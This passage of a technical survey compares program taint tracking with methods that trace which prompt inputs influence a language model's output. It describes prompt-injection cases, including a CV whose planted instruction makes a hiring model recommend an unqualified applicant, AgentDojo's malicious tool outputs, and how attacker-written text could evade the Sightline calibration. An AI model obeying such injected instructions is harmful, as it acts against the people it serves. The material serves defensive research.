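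Taint trackers can carry several labels in one run, up to a limit. An older version of LLVM's *DataFlowSanitizer Design Document* called for more than 100 labels. The version that Ryan and colleagues tested stored each label in two bytes, which allows 65,536 identifiers, and it needed new identifiers for new combinations of labels. It ran out of identifiers and crashed on two of the vulnerabilities described below. According to LLVM, the current design uses one byte, with one bit per label. Combining labels now takes a single OR operation, but only eight labels are available, so giving each byte of a 5,000-byte file its own label would take 625 runs.

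### Known vulnerabilities and new bugs

Ryan and colleagues also tried the method on 21 publicly documented vulnerabilities and identified the exploitable flow in 19.

They then looked for new bugs by tracking slopes into operations that often cause trouble, such as bit shifts and memory copies, and altering the input bytes with the largest slopes. In one case, changing a byte with a large slope at a shift's operand made the shift overflow. A taint label could have shown that the byte reached the shift, but could not have ranked it above the other bytes that did.

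The search with gradients found 22 bugs, of which developers confirmed 20, while the search with taint labels found 15. The gradients also revealed two *side-channel leaks*, where secret data escapes through a by-product of the computation such as its running time. These results are better evidence of usefulness than the F1 scores, because a confirmed bug does not depend on the definition of a real flow. However, they come from only one search method, which gives an advantage to analyses that produce a ranking.

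### Where the real flows were lost

The method misses real flows for three reasons, two of which have a partial counterpart in transformers.

One weakness is that the gradient method samples only a few nearby inputs. With integer division, `x / 100` gives 2 for every `x` from 200 to 299, so at `x` = 250 a search that stops after 10 steps in either direction reports a slope of zero. A taint tracker would pass the label on. These misses accumulate, because a single zero slope anywhere along a route is enough to lose the flow. If a flow had to pass through ten such operations and each independently lost 2% of real flows, only about 82% would survive.

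Something similar happens in a saturated attention head, where the slope is nearly zero although a larger change would matter. Kramár and colleagues recalculate the softmax exactly for the new query or key and use slopes for the rest of the network. Proximal gradient analysis similarly evaluates an operation at other inputs when it has no useful slope, and uses the chain rule elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues know how far to move because the new query or key comes from a contrasting prompt, while Ryan and colleagues have to search for a suitable step.

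The integer division differs from a saturated softmax because its output jumps. A saturated softmax has a tiny slope that grows as the scores move, so Integrated Gradients can recover the effect by averaging slopes along the way. The division rises from 2 to 3 as its input goes from 250 to 350, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Integrated Gradients would add up zeros and give an effect of zero, however many points it used.

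The second reason is that Ryan and colleagues set derivatives to zero at branches. If an input decides which of two constants a program stores, the derivative of the stored value with respect to that input is zero. This limitation matters more outside their test than in it. It probably explains little of the recall lost in the test, because the reference counted only runs that followed the same path. DataFlowSanitizer also ignores influence through branches, yet its recall on `djpeg` was 1.00.

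Ordinary automatic differentiation also ignores branches the program didn't take, even when the program's output never jumps. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) addresses this for operations such as absolute value and maximum. Suppose a program computes `max(a, b)` with `a` = 5 and `b` = 4.99. The usual derivative is 1 for `a` and 0 for `b`, although raising `b` slightly above `a` would reverse them. When the two values are within a chosen tolerance, the paper's software runs the program again with `b` selected and returns both sets of derivatives.

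The number of reruns can double with every close call, so 20 close calls could require over a million. The software also tests each close call separately, so some of the combinations may be impossible for any single nearby input to produce. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) instead translates simple C++ programs into a smooth form whose gradients include the effects of other paths. Both methods were designed for optimization, where an approximate direction is often good enough, and neither is guaranteed to find every flow.

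A transformer has no counterpart to this problem, because it runs the same operations for any text.

The third reason is that the tool handles memory reads incompletely when the input determines the address. Finding a slope for `load(z + x)` requires comparing the contents of neighboring cells. The slope is meaningful if `x` is an index into a table of brightness levels, where neighbors are probably similar, but not if it is an index into a table of functions, where the next entry is an unrelated address. Near the end of a table, the neighboring cell may belong to a different variable.

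Attention resembles a memory read in that a query helps determine where information comes from. But a memory read takes one cell, while a softmax blends all available positions. The blend changes smoothly with the query, so it has an ordinary derivative with respect to the query.

### Training a network to imitate the program

Another way around the missing slopes is to leave the program alone and differentiate a neural network trained to imitate it. She, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neutaint*, ran each program on about 2,000 inputs and recorded which branch conditions held. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, to predict these outcomes from the input bytes. Then they computed the network's gradients and scored byte $j$ by adding up its influence on all the predictions $f_i$:

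$$S_j = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

A list of such scores is called a *saliency map*. Neutaint needs no rules for individual operations, and it can detect influence that passes through branches. In a small XML parser, for example, a slash in the input makes the program set a variable to a constant. A tracker that follows only data misses this connection, but the network can learn it from the recorded outcomes.

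Dongdong She and colleagues tested whether Neutaint could find *hot bytes*, the ones that most influence a program's branches. They assumed that hot bytes lie mainly in the structured parts of a file, such as its header, and measured what share of each tool's top 5% of bytes fell there. Neutaint averaged 68%, libdft 58% and DataFlowSanitizer 53%.

However, the averages cover different programs. Neutaint's average includes `libjpeg`, where it scored only 29% and none of the trackers finished. On the five programs that libdft could analyze, Neutaint scored 76% and libdft 58%. On the two that DataFlowSanitizer could analyze, Neutaint scored about 81% and DataFlowSanitizer about 53%. The published averages therefore understate Neutaint's advantage. Neutaint was also about 40 times faster than libdft with a graphics processor and 10 times faster without one.

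Finding the most influential input bytes, or hot bytes, is easier than finding exactly which byte affects which branch. For `readelf`, which displays the structure of program files, the network had only about 2,000 runs from which to learn how 7,467 input bytes affected 2,122 branch conditions, or nearly 16 million possible pairs. Even if many of the individual slopes are wrong, their sum can still show that the header is influential. Ryan and colleagues compared the two methods and found that Neutaint was better at finding hot bytes but far worse at identifying which byte affected which branch.

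This seems to conflict with the claim by She and colleagues that Neutaint detects 98.7% of flows, against 78% for the best tracker. But that experiment counted a flow as detected if the tool marked the right branch condition as tainted for a given input, even if it did not identify the byte responsible. The experiment also did not penalize false positives, so a tool that marked every condition would have scored 100%.

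Saturation also affects the sum, because Neutaint's network ends in a sigmoid. Other things being equal, a branch with a predicted probability of 0.999 contributes about 1/250 as much to the saliency map as one at 0.5, even if the program's behavior depends heavily on the first branch.

A saliency map also describes the network that imitates the program, and that network may have learned little about the program. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) examined networks of almost the same design. They were used to guide *fuzzing*, the testing of software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and had to predict which parts of the code each input would reach. On the image library `libpng`, their precision was 0.28 and their recall was 0.27. Random guessing would have had a precision of about 0.29, because about 29% of the outcomes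 were positive. The networks' predictions barely changed from one input to the next.

Those measurements are disputed because bugs in the evaluation, including an error in how it collected training data, may have weakened the networks. One of Nicolae and colleagues' objections, which does not depend on the measurements, is that a smooth imitation has to differ from the program at its jumps and branches, where a tester most wants to know what the input does. Proximal gradient analysis evaluates the program's own operations there, so its errors come from which points it evaluates rather than from what a network failed to learn.

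## Taint tracking through a call to a language model

Štorek and colleagues describe a program that screens job applicants. It puts the company's hiring criteria and an applicant's CV into one prompt, and a language model writes a recommendation. The criteria require five years of experience and the applicant has two, but the model recommends the applicant at a salary of 200,000 dollars because the CV contains an instruction to do so.

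A taint tracker can follow the CV's label as far as the prompt, and it can follow any labels on the recommendation through the rest of the program. The step in between consists only of the network's arithmetic, in which yes-or-no labels spread to everything, so the tracker needs another way to determine which labels the recommendation should carry.

### Which labels the answer should carry

The cautious rule gives the model's answer the labels of all its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this rule to agents, which are models that act by calling tools. Each response takes the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in the prompt, a rule the paper calls sound but possibly too conservative. Once an agent has read one untrusted web page, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including answers that don't depend on the page. This over-tainting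 is called *label creep*. Some program analyses instead drop all labels at the call, which misses every real flow through the model.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the cautious rule is wrong on calls from open-source programs. The prompts in these calls are templates with *placeholders*, which the program fills with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Between 12% and 14% of the placeholders did not reach the answer. The cautious rule is therefore right about most inputs to a single call, but a wrong label on one answer passes into every later prompt that includes that answer.

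These percentages measure how often the answer visibly uses a placeholder (reach), not how sensitive the answer is to small perturbations (local flow). Suppose a model reads a customer's message and replies "refund" with a probability of 0.9999. The message determined the reply, so it reaches the answer, but perturbing the message slightly would barely change that probability. A taint tracker needs to measure reach, because a decision based on untrusted text should carry the untrusted label regardless of the probability the model assigned to it.

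Under the definition of reach, the placeholder counts as unused if the model refuses a request, even though a refusal can reveal something about the text that caused it.

Standard taint is a yes-or-no property. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) instead treats a call to a language model as a channel that can carry none, some or all of an input. It divides that range into five levels, each with its own rule for propagating taint. A tracker could then treat an output that copies a password differently from a one-word verdict about the password.

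### Attention as the route for labels

Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, relies on the fact that only attention moves information between positions in a standard transformer. Take one head, and let position $t$ attend to an earlier position $s$ with weight $a_{ts}$. The slope of the head's output $o_t$ with respect to the normalized stream $\hat{h}_s$ at position $s$ is

$$a_{ts}\,(G_{\text{value}} + G_{\text{key}}), \qquad G_{\text{value}} = W_O W_V, \qquad G_{\text{key}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_O\,(v_s - \bar{o}_t)\,(W_K^{\top} q_t)^{\top}$$

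The matrices $W_V$ and $W_K$ compute values and keys, $W_O$ is the output matrix, and $\bar{o}_t$ is the weighted average of the values. A change at $s$ can alter the value that the head copies, which gives $G_{\text{value}}$. It can also alter the key, and therefore how much attention $s$ receives, which gives $G_{\text{key}}$. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so the slope is at most $a_{ts}c_{ts}$, where $c_{ts}$ depends on the sizes of the matrices and vectors.

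To cover the whole network, they give every position a number $\theta$ that bounds its sensitivity to the placeholder. It starts at 1 for positions inside the placeholder and 0 elsewhere, and each layer updates it:

$$\theta_j^{\text{new}} = \Lambda_j\,\theta_j + \rho_j\,r_j, \qquad r_j = \sum_{h}\sum_{i<j} c_{ji}^{h}\,a_{ji}^{h}\,\theta_i$$

The first term is what position $j$ already had, and $r_j$ is what it receives from earlier positions through each head $h$. The factors $\Lambda$, $\rho$ and $c$ bound how much the layer can amplify a change.

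Suppose all these factors are 1 and each layer has one head. Position 1 is the placeholder. Position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.1, and position 3 attends to position 1 with weight 0.01 and to position 2 with weight 0.2. After one layer, position 2 has a taint of 0.1 and position 3 has a taint of 0.01. If the second layer has the same weights, position 3 keeps its 0.01, receives another 0.01 directly from position 1, and receives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 through position 2. Its total is then 0.04.

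Xu and colleagues call this *quantitative taint propagation*. Replacing every positive number with 1 and addition with OR would turn it back into ordinary taint tracking.

The bound holds only to first order, meaning for very small changes. In ordinary attention it is never zero, because some route of attention always leads from the placeholder to the answer. It can also become very loose, because the factors multiply from layer to layer. If each of 36 layers could amplify a change by 20%, the bound would grow about 700-fold. Sightline therefore uses the theorem to decide what to measure, not which labels to drop. It measures the direct attention from the positions producing the answer to each placeholder. In Qwen3-8B, this direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing a placeholder.

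In a hybrid model's state-space layers, a position can control how quickly the layer discards earlier content, so a placeholder can erase what came before it even if nothing later reads the placeholder itself. Xu and colleagues compare this to influence through a branch. Sightline reads only the attention layers of hybrid models, so it doesn't measure this second route.

### Bounding local flow in bits

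Štorek and colleagues instead use gradients to bound local flow. They add random noise $U$ of variance $\tau$ to the vectors of a chosen stretch of the prompt and use *mutual information* to quantify how much the next token $Y$ reveals about the noise. Mutual information is zero if the token is independent of the noise and grows as the noise affects the token more.

Computing it exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise, so they derive an approximation. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the chosen stretch to the final hidden state, $W$ the matrix that produces the logits, and $p$ the vector of next-token probabilities. Then

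$$M = J^{\top} W^{\top} F\, W J, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information* of the softmax, which measures how far the probabilities move when the logits change slightly. The method's score, GIF, is

$$\mathrm{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M) \le \tfrac{\tau}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,M$$

and their theorem guarantees that

$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF} + o(\tau)$$

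where $o(\tau)$ stands for an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$ as the noise gets smaller. For the job application, they estimate a flow of 82 bits from the injected instruction, 27 from the company's criteria and 16 from the rest.

In practice they estimate only the trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries. They multiply $M$ by random vectors, with one forward and one backward derivative pass per vector, and average the results. On 150 output tokens, even the version of this estimate that needed the least computation ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did, with a rank correlation of 0.957.

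The theorem is about vanishingly small noise, so it cannot show that an input is unused. Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turns private notes into a public comment, which includes the neighbor's name but not the home address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, while attention in the last layer gives it 9%, and they present this as showing that GIF can certify zero flow. But a score of zero still leaves the $o(\tau)$ term, and it doesn't show what the model would have written if the notes had contained a different address.

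The Fisher matrix also shrinks as the model becomes confident. With two possible tokens and an input that moves the logit difference one for one, $M$ is $p(1-p)$, the same expression as the slope of a saturating attention weight. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, the score approaches 0 as the top probability approaches 1.

### Why neither strong nor weak signals settle the matter

Heavy attention to an input does not prove that the model used it. A head can attend almost entirely to one position and have no net effect, because its value and output matrices erase the information there or because another head exactly cancels its output. In one of the recorded calls, the model attends to both a query and a delimiter in the prompt while producing its answer, but only the query determines the answer.

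Weak attention to a placeholder does not prove that its content cannot affect the answer. Xu and colleagues construct a head that chooses between a placeholder with score $20u$ and another position with score 0. When the placeholder's content makes $u = -1$, its attention weight is about two billionths. Different content with $u = 1$ would receive nearly all the attention and flip the answer. This is another case of the saturated softmax, and they compare it to a branch that a program did not take. Such extreme cases did not occur in their data. Each of the 11,746 real flows in Qwen3-8B received a weight of at least 0.01 from 11 or more heads, and half of them received it from over 1,000 of the model's 1,152 heads.

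A small gradient is no better as evidence, because a confident prediction has small slopes even when a different input would reverse it.

Removing an input and checking whether the answer changes is an unreliable test of influence when the same content appears twice in the prompt, because the model can use the other copy. The test also fails when the model would give the same answer by default. For example, a spam filter may answer "not spam" to both a friendly message and an empty one, so removing the message doesn't change the answer, even though replacing it with an advertisement would.

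Any method that drops labels on this kind of evidence will therefore sometimes drop a correct one.

### Learning which attention counts

For every head and placeholder, Sightline records the average attention from the positions producing the answer, the highest attention from any one of them, and the placeholder's share of the total attention to the prompt. It takes the logarithm of each value, so a difference between 0.0001 and 0.001 counts as much as one between 0.1 and 1. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per placeholder. A logistic regression, trained on calls with known labels, combines them into one score. In the example above, the query scored +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

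Some heads get a negative weight in this score, so more attention to an input can count as evidence that the model did not use it. An example from Xu and colleagues shows why the score needs negative weights. Head A gives a weight of 0.6 to input 0 and 0.4 to input 1. Head C attends only to input 0 and writes −0.6 times what A would write for full attention. Input 0 then contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while input 1 contributes 0.4. Both heads attend more to input 0 than to input 1, so a score that could only rise with attention would rank the unused input above the used one. Constraining the regression this way lowered its AUC on the development data from 96.5% to about 92%.

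The negative weights also mean that more attention can lower a score. The theorem then no longer justifies using the bound on $\theta$ to drop a label, so the guarantee has to be statistical.

### Choosing how many real flows to miss

The calibration method is called *conformal prediction*. Xu and colleagues group repositories with their forks into families and draw one real flow at random from each family. They take only one because calls in the same program tend to share a template and fail together. If there are $n$ families and the acceptable miss rate is $\alpha$, they compute

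$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

and use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. Sightline keeps the label of any placeholder that scores at least this much and drops the rest.

With 999 families and a miss rate of 1%, $k$ is 10. A real flow from a new family is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks among the others, so the chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest score is at most 1%. This bound holds however poor the scores are, but random scores would prune only about 1% of the spurious flows. With fewer than 99 families, $k$ is 0 and the method keeps every label.

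The argument requires the new family to be *exchangeable* with the calibration families, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Calls from similar programs may approximately meet this condition. Text that an attacker writes to get a low score does not meet it, so the 1% does not apply to that text.

Even when the assumption holds, the 1% miss rate is an average over calls and possible calibration sets, so the rate may be higher for some kinds of call or for a particular user's calibration set. Xu and colleagues also compute a stricter threshold, with at most a 10% chance of drawing a calibration set that gives a miss rate above 1%.

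### Results on programs that training never saw

The test used 19,672 placeholder-answer pairs from 2,103 repository families, with 4,918 pairs from each of four models. Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B are ordinary transformers, while Nemotron 3 Nano 4B is a hybrid in which only 4 of the 42 layers are attention layers. Sightline's regression was trained on a separate set of 8,105 pairs.

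Running thousands of unfamiliar applications would have required their keys, services and users, so a language model instead filled each placeholder with a plausible value based on the surrounding code. Three other models then judged whether each answer reflected each placeholder, and their majority verdict served as the reference. A "missed flow" therefore means only a flow that these models could detect in the text.

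The seven baselines cover the kinds of evidence discussed above. Leave-one-out removes one placeholder, ContextCite removes many random combinations, and replacement substitutes another value. AttnTrace and AT2 use attention, RTBAS combines attention with gradients, and GIF uses the Fisher matrix. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for used and unused placeholders, and labelling everything scores about 47%. For Qwen3-8B, the results in percent were:

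| Method | Macro-F1 | AUC, most confident fifth of answers | AUC, content duplicated | Spurious flows pruned at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 65.6 |
| replacement | 80.2 | 87.3 | 91.8 | 22.2 |
| leave-one-out | 77.5 | 84.2 | 67.1 | 14.1 |
| ContextCite | 76.6 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 15.8 |
| RTBAS | 72.9 | 83.2 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| AT2 | 71.6 | 88.7 | 95.5 | 15.2 |
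| AttnTrace | 65.5 | 86.3 | 70.6 | 26.8 |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 59.6 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 0.6 |

Leave-one-out and GIF were weak in the cases expected from the theory. Across the four models, adding two extra copies of the content lowered leave-one-out's AUC from at least 92.9% to between 54.0% and 68.8%, while Sightline's stayed at 99.0% or above. On the most confident answers, GIF scored 19 to 34 points lower than Sightline.

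At a miss rate of about 1%, Sightline pruned 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows, depending on the model. The best baseline for each model pruned 22.4% to 37.7%. With the stricter threshold, Sightline pruned 33.7% to 58.0%. When the calibration came from a different collection of about 150 repository families, the share pruned fell from 65.6% to 56.2% for Qwen3-8B and by at most about 4 percentage points for the other models.

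A method does badly in the last column of the table if it gives more than 1% of real flows a score near zero, because the threshold then has to drop below those scores and the method can prune almost nothing. GIF gives near-zero scores to real flows into confident answers, and for one in five Qwen3-8B outputs, the model assigned less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

Some of Sightline's lead could come from training on labels made the same way as the reference. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each baseline the same training labels, the lengths of the texts and the number of placeholders. All seven baselines still scored 3.2 to 23.8 points of Macro-F1 below Sightline. Xu and colleagues also planted unusual names and numbers in prompts and found 476 answers that repeated them word for word. Sightline detected all 476 without relying on any judge's opinion, though verbatim copying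 is the easiest kind of flow to detect.

Suppose 130 of 1,000 placeholders are unused. Labelling everything would produce 130 wrong labels. At the rates for Qwen3-8B, Sightline would remove about 85 of these, but also about 9 correct labels. A defence that needed one of those 9 labels could miss an attack.

Xu and colleagues tested such a defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by an agent's tools contains malicious instructions. With an allowed miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the label creep, and a policy that blocks consequential actions carrying an untrusted label still stopped all 34 attack calls. This result is encouraging, but zero failures in 34 calls would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, assuming the calls were independent. The injected instructions were also written to mislead the agent, not to evade Sightline.

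Sightline needs one forward pass, which takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while asking one model to judge a single placeholder takes about 13 seconds and costs about 4 cents. If a closed model's attention isn't available outside the company, Sightline can run an open model on the same prompt and answer and use its attention instead. Across twelve such pairings, the change in Macro-F1 ranged from −4.2 to +3.2 points.

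### Why GIF did better in its own tests

Štorek and colleagues also used AgentDojo, along with two other agent benchmarks, to test GIF. They measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring input tokens that belonged to the injected or private text, and used it to separate runs that broke the security policy from runs that did not. Averaged over six models, GIF's AUC was 0.91, 0.92 and 0.75 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57 for RTBAS.

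Much of the difference between the two evaluations' results probably comes from what each one tests. This test ranks the tokens of one prompt against each other for a given output token. Confidence shrinks all of their scores together, so their order stays mostly the same. Sightline's test applies one threshold to scores from thousands of different calls, and the shrinking makes that threshold fail.

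A simpler method in the same experiment, which uses only the gradient of the chosen token's logit, scored 0.90, 0.92 and 0.74. The Fisher matrix therefore added little to the ranking at this cut-off, although it is the reason the score can be interpreted in bits.

GIF's ranking is useful for choosing which passages to show a second model that makes the final decision. When given only the top-ranked passages, the second model performed between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as when given the full text. On AgentDojo and one other benchmark, it needed about a third of the tokens.

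### Running the model again without the untrusted text

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, avoid having to trust any estimate of influence. They look for a smaller set of documents that supports the same answer, and then produce the answer again from that set alone:

1. Run the model on all the documents and record its answer.
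2. Keep only the documents that a less restrictive label allows, such as the trusted ones, and compute how probable the recorded answer is now.
3. If the answer is still nearly as probable, run the model again on the reduced set.
4. Return the new answer with the less restrictive label.

The test in step 2 uses *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Suppose the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 with all the documents, and 0.85 and 0.8 with only the trusted ones. The perplexity rises from 1.18 to 1.21. The method accepts the reduced set if that increase is within a chosen tolerance.

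In one example, a user asks for the population of New York City, and a web search returns a trusted page and an untrusted page with about the same figure. The cautious rule labels the answer untrusted because one of the pages is untrusted. But the trusted page is enough to answer the question, so a new answer based on that page alone can carry the trusted label.

An error in step 2 can make the answer worse but cannot let untrusted text into it, even if a malicious document manipulates the comparison, because the second run never receives that text. For the same reason, duplicated content is harmless here, although it makes leave-one-out fail as a test of influence. A narrow information leak remains because the decision to drop a document depends on the first answer. Someone who sees a less restrictive label learns that the excluded documents were not needed, much as an untaken branch reveals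 something about its condition.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on questions with 14 documents, each with its own label, which allows 16,384 combinations. The search found exactly the right sets for 86% of questions. When asked directly which documents mattered, the 7-billion-parameter model was right for 1.6% of questions and the 70-billion-parameter model for 12.7%. On news articles, which were harder, the smaller model improved the label in 57% of the cases where an improvement was possible, but 23% of those improvements dropped a document that the answer needed.

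The amount of extra computation depends on the labels. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", the method adds one check and one more run. If every document has its own incomparable label, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of documents. The method also doesn't help when only the untrusted document contains the answer.

### Origin labels inside the network

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, put the labels into the transformer. The application gives every token one of four numbers: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted text. A learned vector for each number joins the token's own vector at the input. Each attention score then receives an extra term that depends only on the two origins:

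$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i r_j}$$

Here $r_i$ is the origin of the attending position and $r_j$ is the origin of the position it attends to. All heads and layers share the 4 × 4 table $B$. Before the final stage of training, its entries are strongly negative where the model's output or trusted text attends to untrusted text, and zero elsewhere. The table suppresses attention from trusted text because untrusted content could otherwise reach the answer in two steps, through the trusted text. An entry of −10 would reduce an untrusted position's weight relative to the others by a factor of about 22,000.

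This design is meant to reduce influence, whereas a taint tracker reports it. The answer has no label, but a conservative tracker would still mark it as untrusted because the attention weights, though small, are never zero.

The defence was effective in tests. On three kinds of attack absent from training, injected instructions succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B in at most 0.03% of cases, compared with 17% to 24% for the original model and 0.3% to 8.6% for a model given the same final training without origin labels. When attackers with full access to the model's weights optimized their text against it, one method succeeded 1.4% of the time, down from 51%. Setting $B$ to zero after training raised the success rate on the three unseen attacks to between 68% and 90%, far above the original model's rate. The trained network evidently relies on $B$, but a network trained without it would have learned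 to resist in other ways, as the version without origin labels did.

In the training data, Zhang and colleagues inserted each malicious instruction into an otherwise trusted document and marked only the instruction as untrusted. An application that could label text this precisely could delete the instruction instead. In practice, an application could identify only that an email or web page came from outside, so it would have to mark the whole text as untrusted, and the network would then suppress the useful content along with the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest finer divisions, such as separate origins for trusted and untrusted documents. Their test of general usefulness does not measure the loss of useful content, because it consists of open-ended instructions with no retrieved documents.

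## Which repairs from taint analysis carry over to transformers

Designers of taint trackers have spent about twenty years repairing errors in taint labels, and several repairs to attribution scores resemble theirs. Some researchers draw the connection themselves. Xu and colleagues call their bound on attention quantitative taint propagation, and Ryan and colleagues built their gradient method inside a taint tracker. The other pairings below are based only on similarities in how the methods work, because the papers on attribution patching do not describe their repairs as borrowed from taint analysis.

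### Exact rules for known operations

The oldest repair is a special rule for an operation that the general rule gets wrong. As Schwartz and colleagues note, TaintCheck and a later tracker called TEMU both clear the label on the result of $a \oplus a$. Trackers need many such rules, because descriptions of the x86 instruction set run to thousands of pages and many instructions have their own exceptions. Yan and Yin surveyed several trackers with hand-written rules and found that every one either missed real flows or reported false ones.

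The nearest counterpart in a transformer is the query-key fix, which recomputes the softmax exactly instead of approximating it from its slope. Transformers have few special cases because they repeat a handful of operations, mainly matrix multiplication, softmax, normalization and an activation function. A researcher could quickly write an exact treatment for each.

Clearing the taint label on a zeroed register prevents that label from causing further errors in anything the program computes from the register. The query-key fix is less complete, because the estimate still relies on gradients for the rest of the network, where Zhang and Wang locate most of the error. They argue that most of the route from a neuron to the metric is linear, so the neuron's own activation function contributes little to the total curvature unless a later nonlinearity happens to line up with the change.

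They tested this argument on MLP neurons but not on the softmax, and their error figures for neuron inputs show that the next operation can matter too. Exact rules therefore carry over for queries, keys and neuron inputs, which feed directly into a sharply curved function, but they offer little for the output of an attention head. Extending the repair step by step through the later layers would amount to activation patching, because computing every later operation exactly means rerunning the model.

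### Rules learned by experiment

In *One Engine To Serve ’em All*, Chua, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced hand-written rules with experiments on individual instructions. Their tool, TaintInduce, treats an instruction as a black box. It sets the registers and memory to some starting state, flips one input bit, runs the instruction and records which output bits change. It repeats this for every input bit and for many starting states.

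The bitwise AND of a labelled `a` = 11 and an unlabelled `b` = 01 is 01. Flipping the upper bit of `a` leaves the result unchanged, while flipping the lower bit changes it to 00, so only the lower bit passes on its label. Passing on labels only from bits that affect the result solves the masking problem described earlier, which Chua and colleagues found in two established trackers, libdft and Triton. They also found that libdft has no labels for the processor's flags, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, so it misses any influence that passes through them.

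The learned rule for output bit $j$ has the form

$$\text{if } \varphi_j(S):\quad T'_j = \bigvee_{i \in M_j} T_i, \qquad \text{otherwise } T'_j = 0$$

where $S$ is the state before the instruction, $T_i$ is the label on input bit $i$, and $M_j$ is the set of input bits that changed bit $j$ in the experiments. The condition $\varphi_j$ restricts the rule to certain states. In its exact mode, TaintInduce applies a rule only in states it has observed. By default it extrapolates to others, which is faster but can produce false labels.

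In tests covering millions of executed instructions, the learned rules agreed with libdft, Triton and TEMU 93.27% of the time. The established tools over-tainted in about 6.64% of cases and the learned rules in 0.09%. The learned rules did less well when counted by instruction. Of the 1,530 instructions whose rules Chua and colleagues checked automatically, a little over 1,064 had rules free of over-tainting. The much lower error rate in real runs suggests that programs spend most of their time on instructions whose rules are easy to learn.

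Flipping one bit at a time can also miss the joint effect of several bits. If both inputs to an AND are labelled and both are 0, flipping either one leaves the result at 0, but an attacker who controls both bits can set the result to 1. Activation patching can likewise miss the joint effect of a pair of components when it changes only one of them.

Guided-AP, which learns its corrections from a few exact measurements, is the closest counterpart for attribution scores. It worked well within a single prompt but unreliably across prompts. Chua and colleagues explain that a few samples are enough for a processor because most instructions respond either strongly to a given input or not at all, and the same instruction behaves the same way in every program. An attention head's error, however, depends on how later layers process its output, which varies with the text.

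Sightline also learns its rules from examples, and they still worked on programs outside its training data. Its task, determining whether a piece of text reached the output, was easier, and it had thousands of labelled calls to learn from. Learned rules seem to generalize better when they produce a yes or no than when they correct a number.

A recent variation uses a language model to generate a candidate rule and a program to check it. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026), the candidate rule is a summary of which inputs of a library method can reach which outputs. The checker tries to prove that every flow missing from the summary is impossible. On 97 summaries from six large Go programs, it proved that the summaries missed no flows for 93% of the methods they covered.

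Ranking components with attribution patching and then patching the top ones follows a similar pattern, but the check is weaker. It tests only reported flows, whereas Kishor and colleagues test unreported ones. It also covers only one pair of prompts, not every run as a proof about a method does.

### Measuring how much control an input has

A label on a jump target does not distinguish an attacker who can send the program anywhere from one who can choose among six harmless functions. *Channel capacity* does. For a program with no randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of different outputs that the input can produce:

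$$C = \log_2 \big|\{f(x) : x \text{ is a possible input}\}\big|$$

Suppose `x` is one byte, and the program keeps one byte of each result:

| Expression | Possible results | Capacity | Taint label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x - x` | 1 | 0 bits | yes |
| `x > 100` | 2 | 1 bit | yes |
| `x & 0x0F` | 16 | 4 bits | yes |
| `x + 5` | 256 | 8 bits | yes |

Newsome, McCamant and Song applied this measure in 2009 to the alarms of a taint tracker that looked for hijacked jumps. They used a logic solver to count or bound the possible jump targets. A lookup in a table of six functions, like the one in tcpdump, has a capacity of about 2.6 bits, while a jump to a 32-bit address supplied entirely by the attacker has a capacity of 32 bits. The measure separated real attacks by worms such as Blaster from false alarms, sorting that analysts would otherwise have had to do by hand.

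Counting outputs becomes hard when a program is large. McCamant and Ernst (2008), in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, treat a run as a network of pipes, each as wide as the number of bits it can carry. The output can reveal no more than the maximum flow from the secret input to the public output. If a program computes `b := (h > 100)` from a secret 32-bit number `h` and prints `b` ten times, ten outputs carry a label, but all of the information passed through a single one-bit pipe. Once the analysis has found the *minimum cut*, the narrowest set of pipes separating input from output, checking later runs against the same policy takes much less work. McCamant and Ernst tried the method on five real programs, three of them with more than 250,000 lines of code, and found a previously unknown bug that violated one of the policies.

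An effect size looks like a natural counterpart, since it too replaces a yes-or-no label with a quantity. But the two can rank inputs in opposite orders. Let `x` be a byte again:

| Function | Capacity | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 if `x` is at least 128, otherwise 0 | 1 bit | 1000 |
| `x` divided by 1000, with no rounding | 8 bits | 0.255 |

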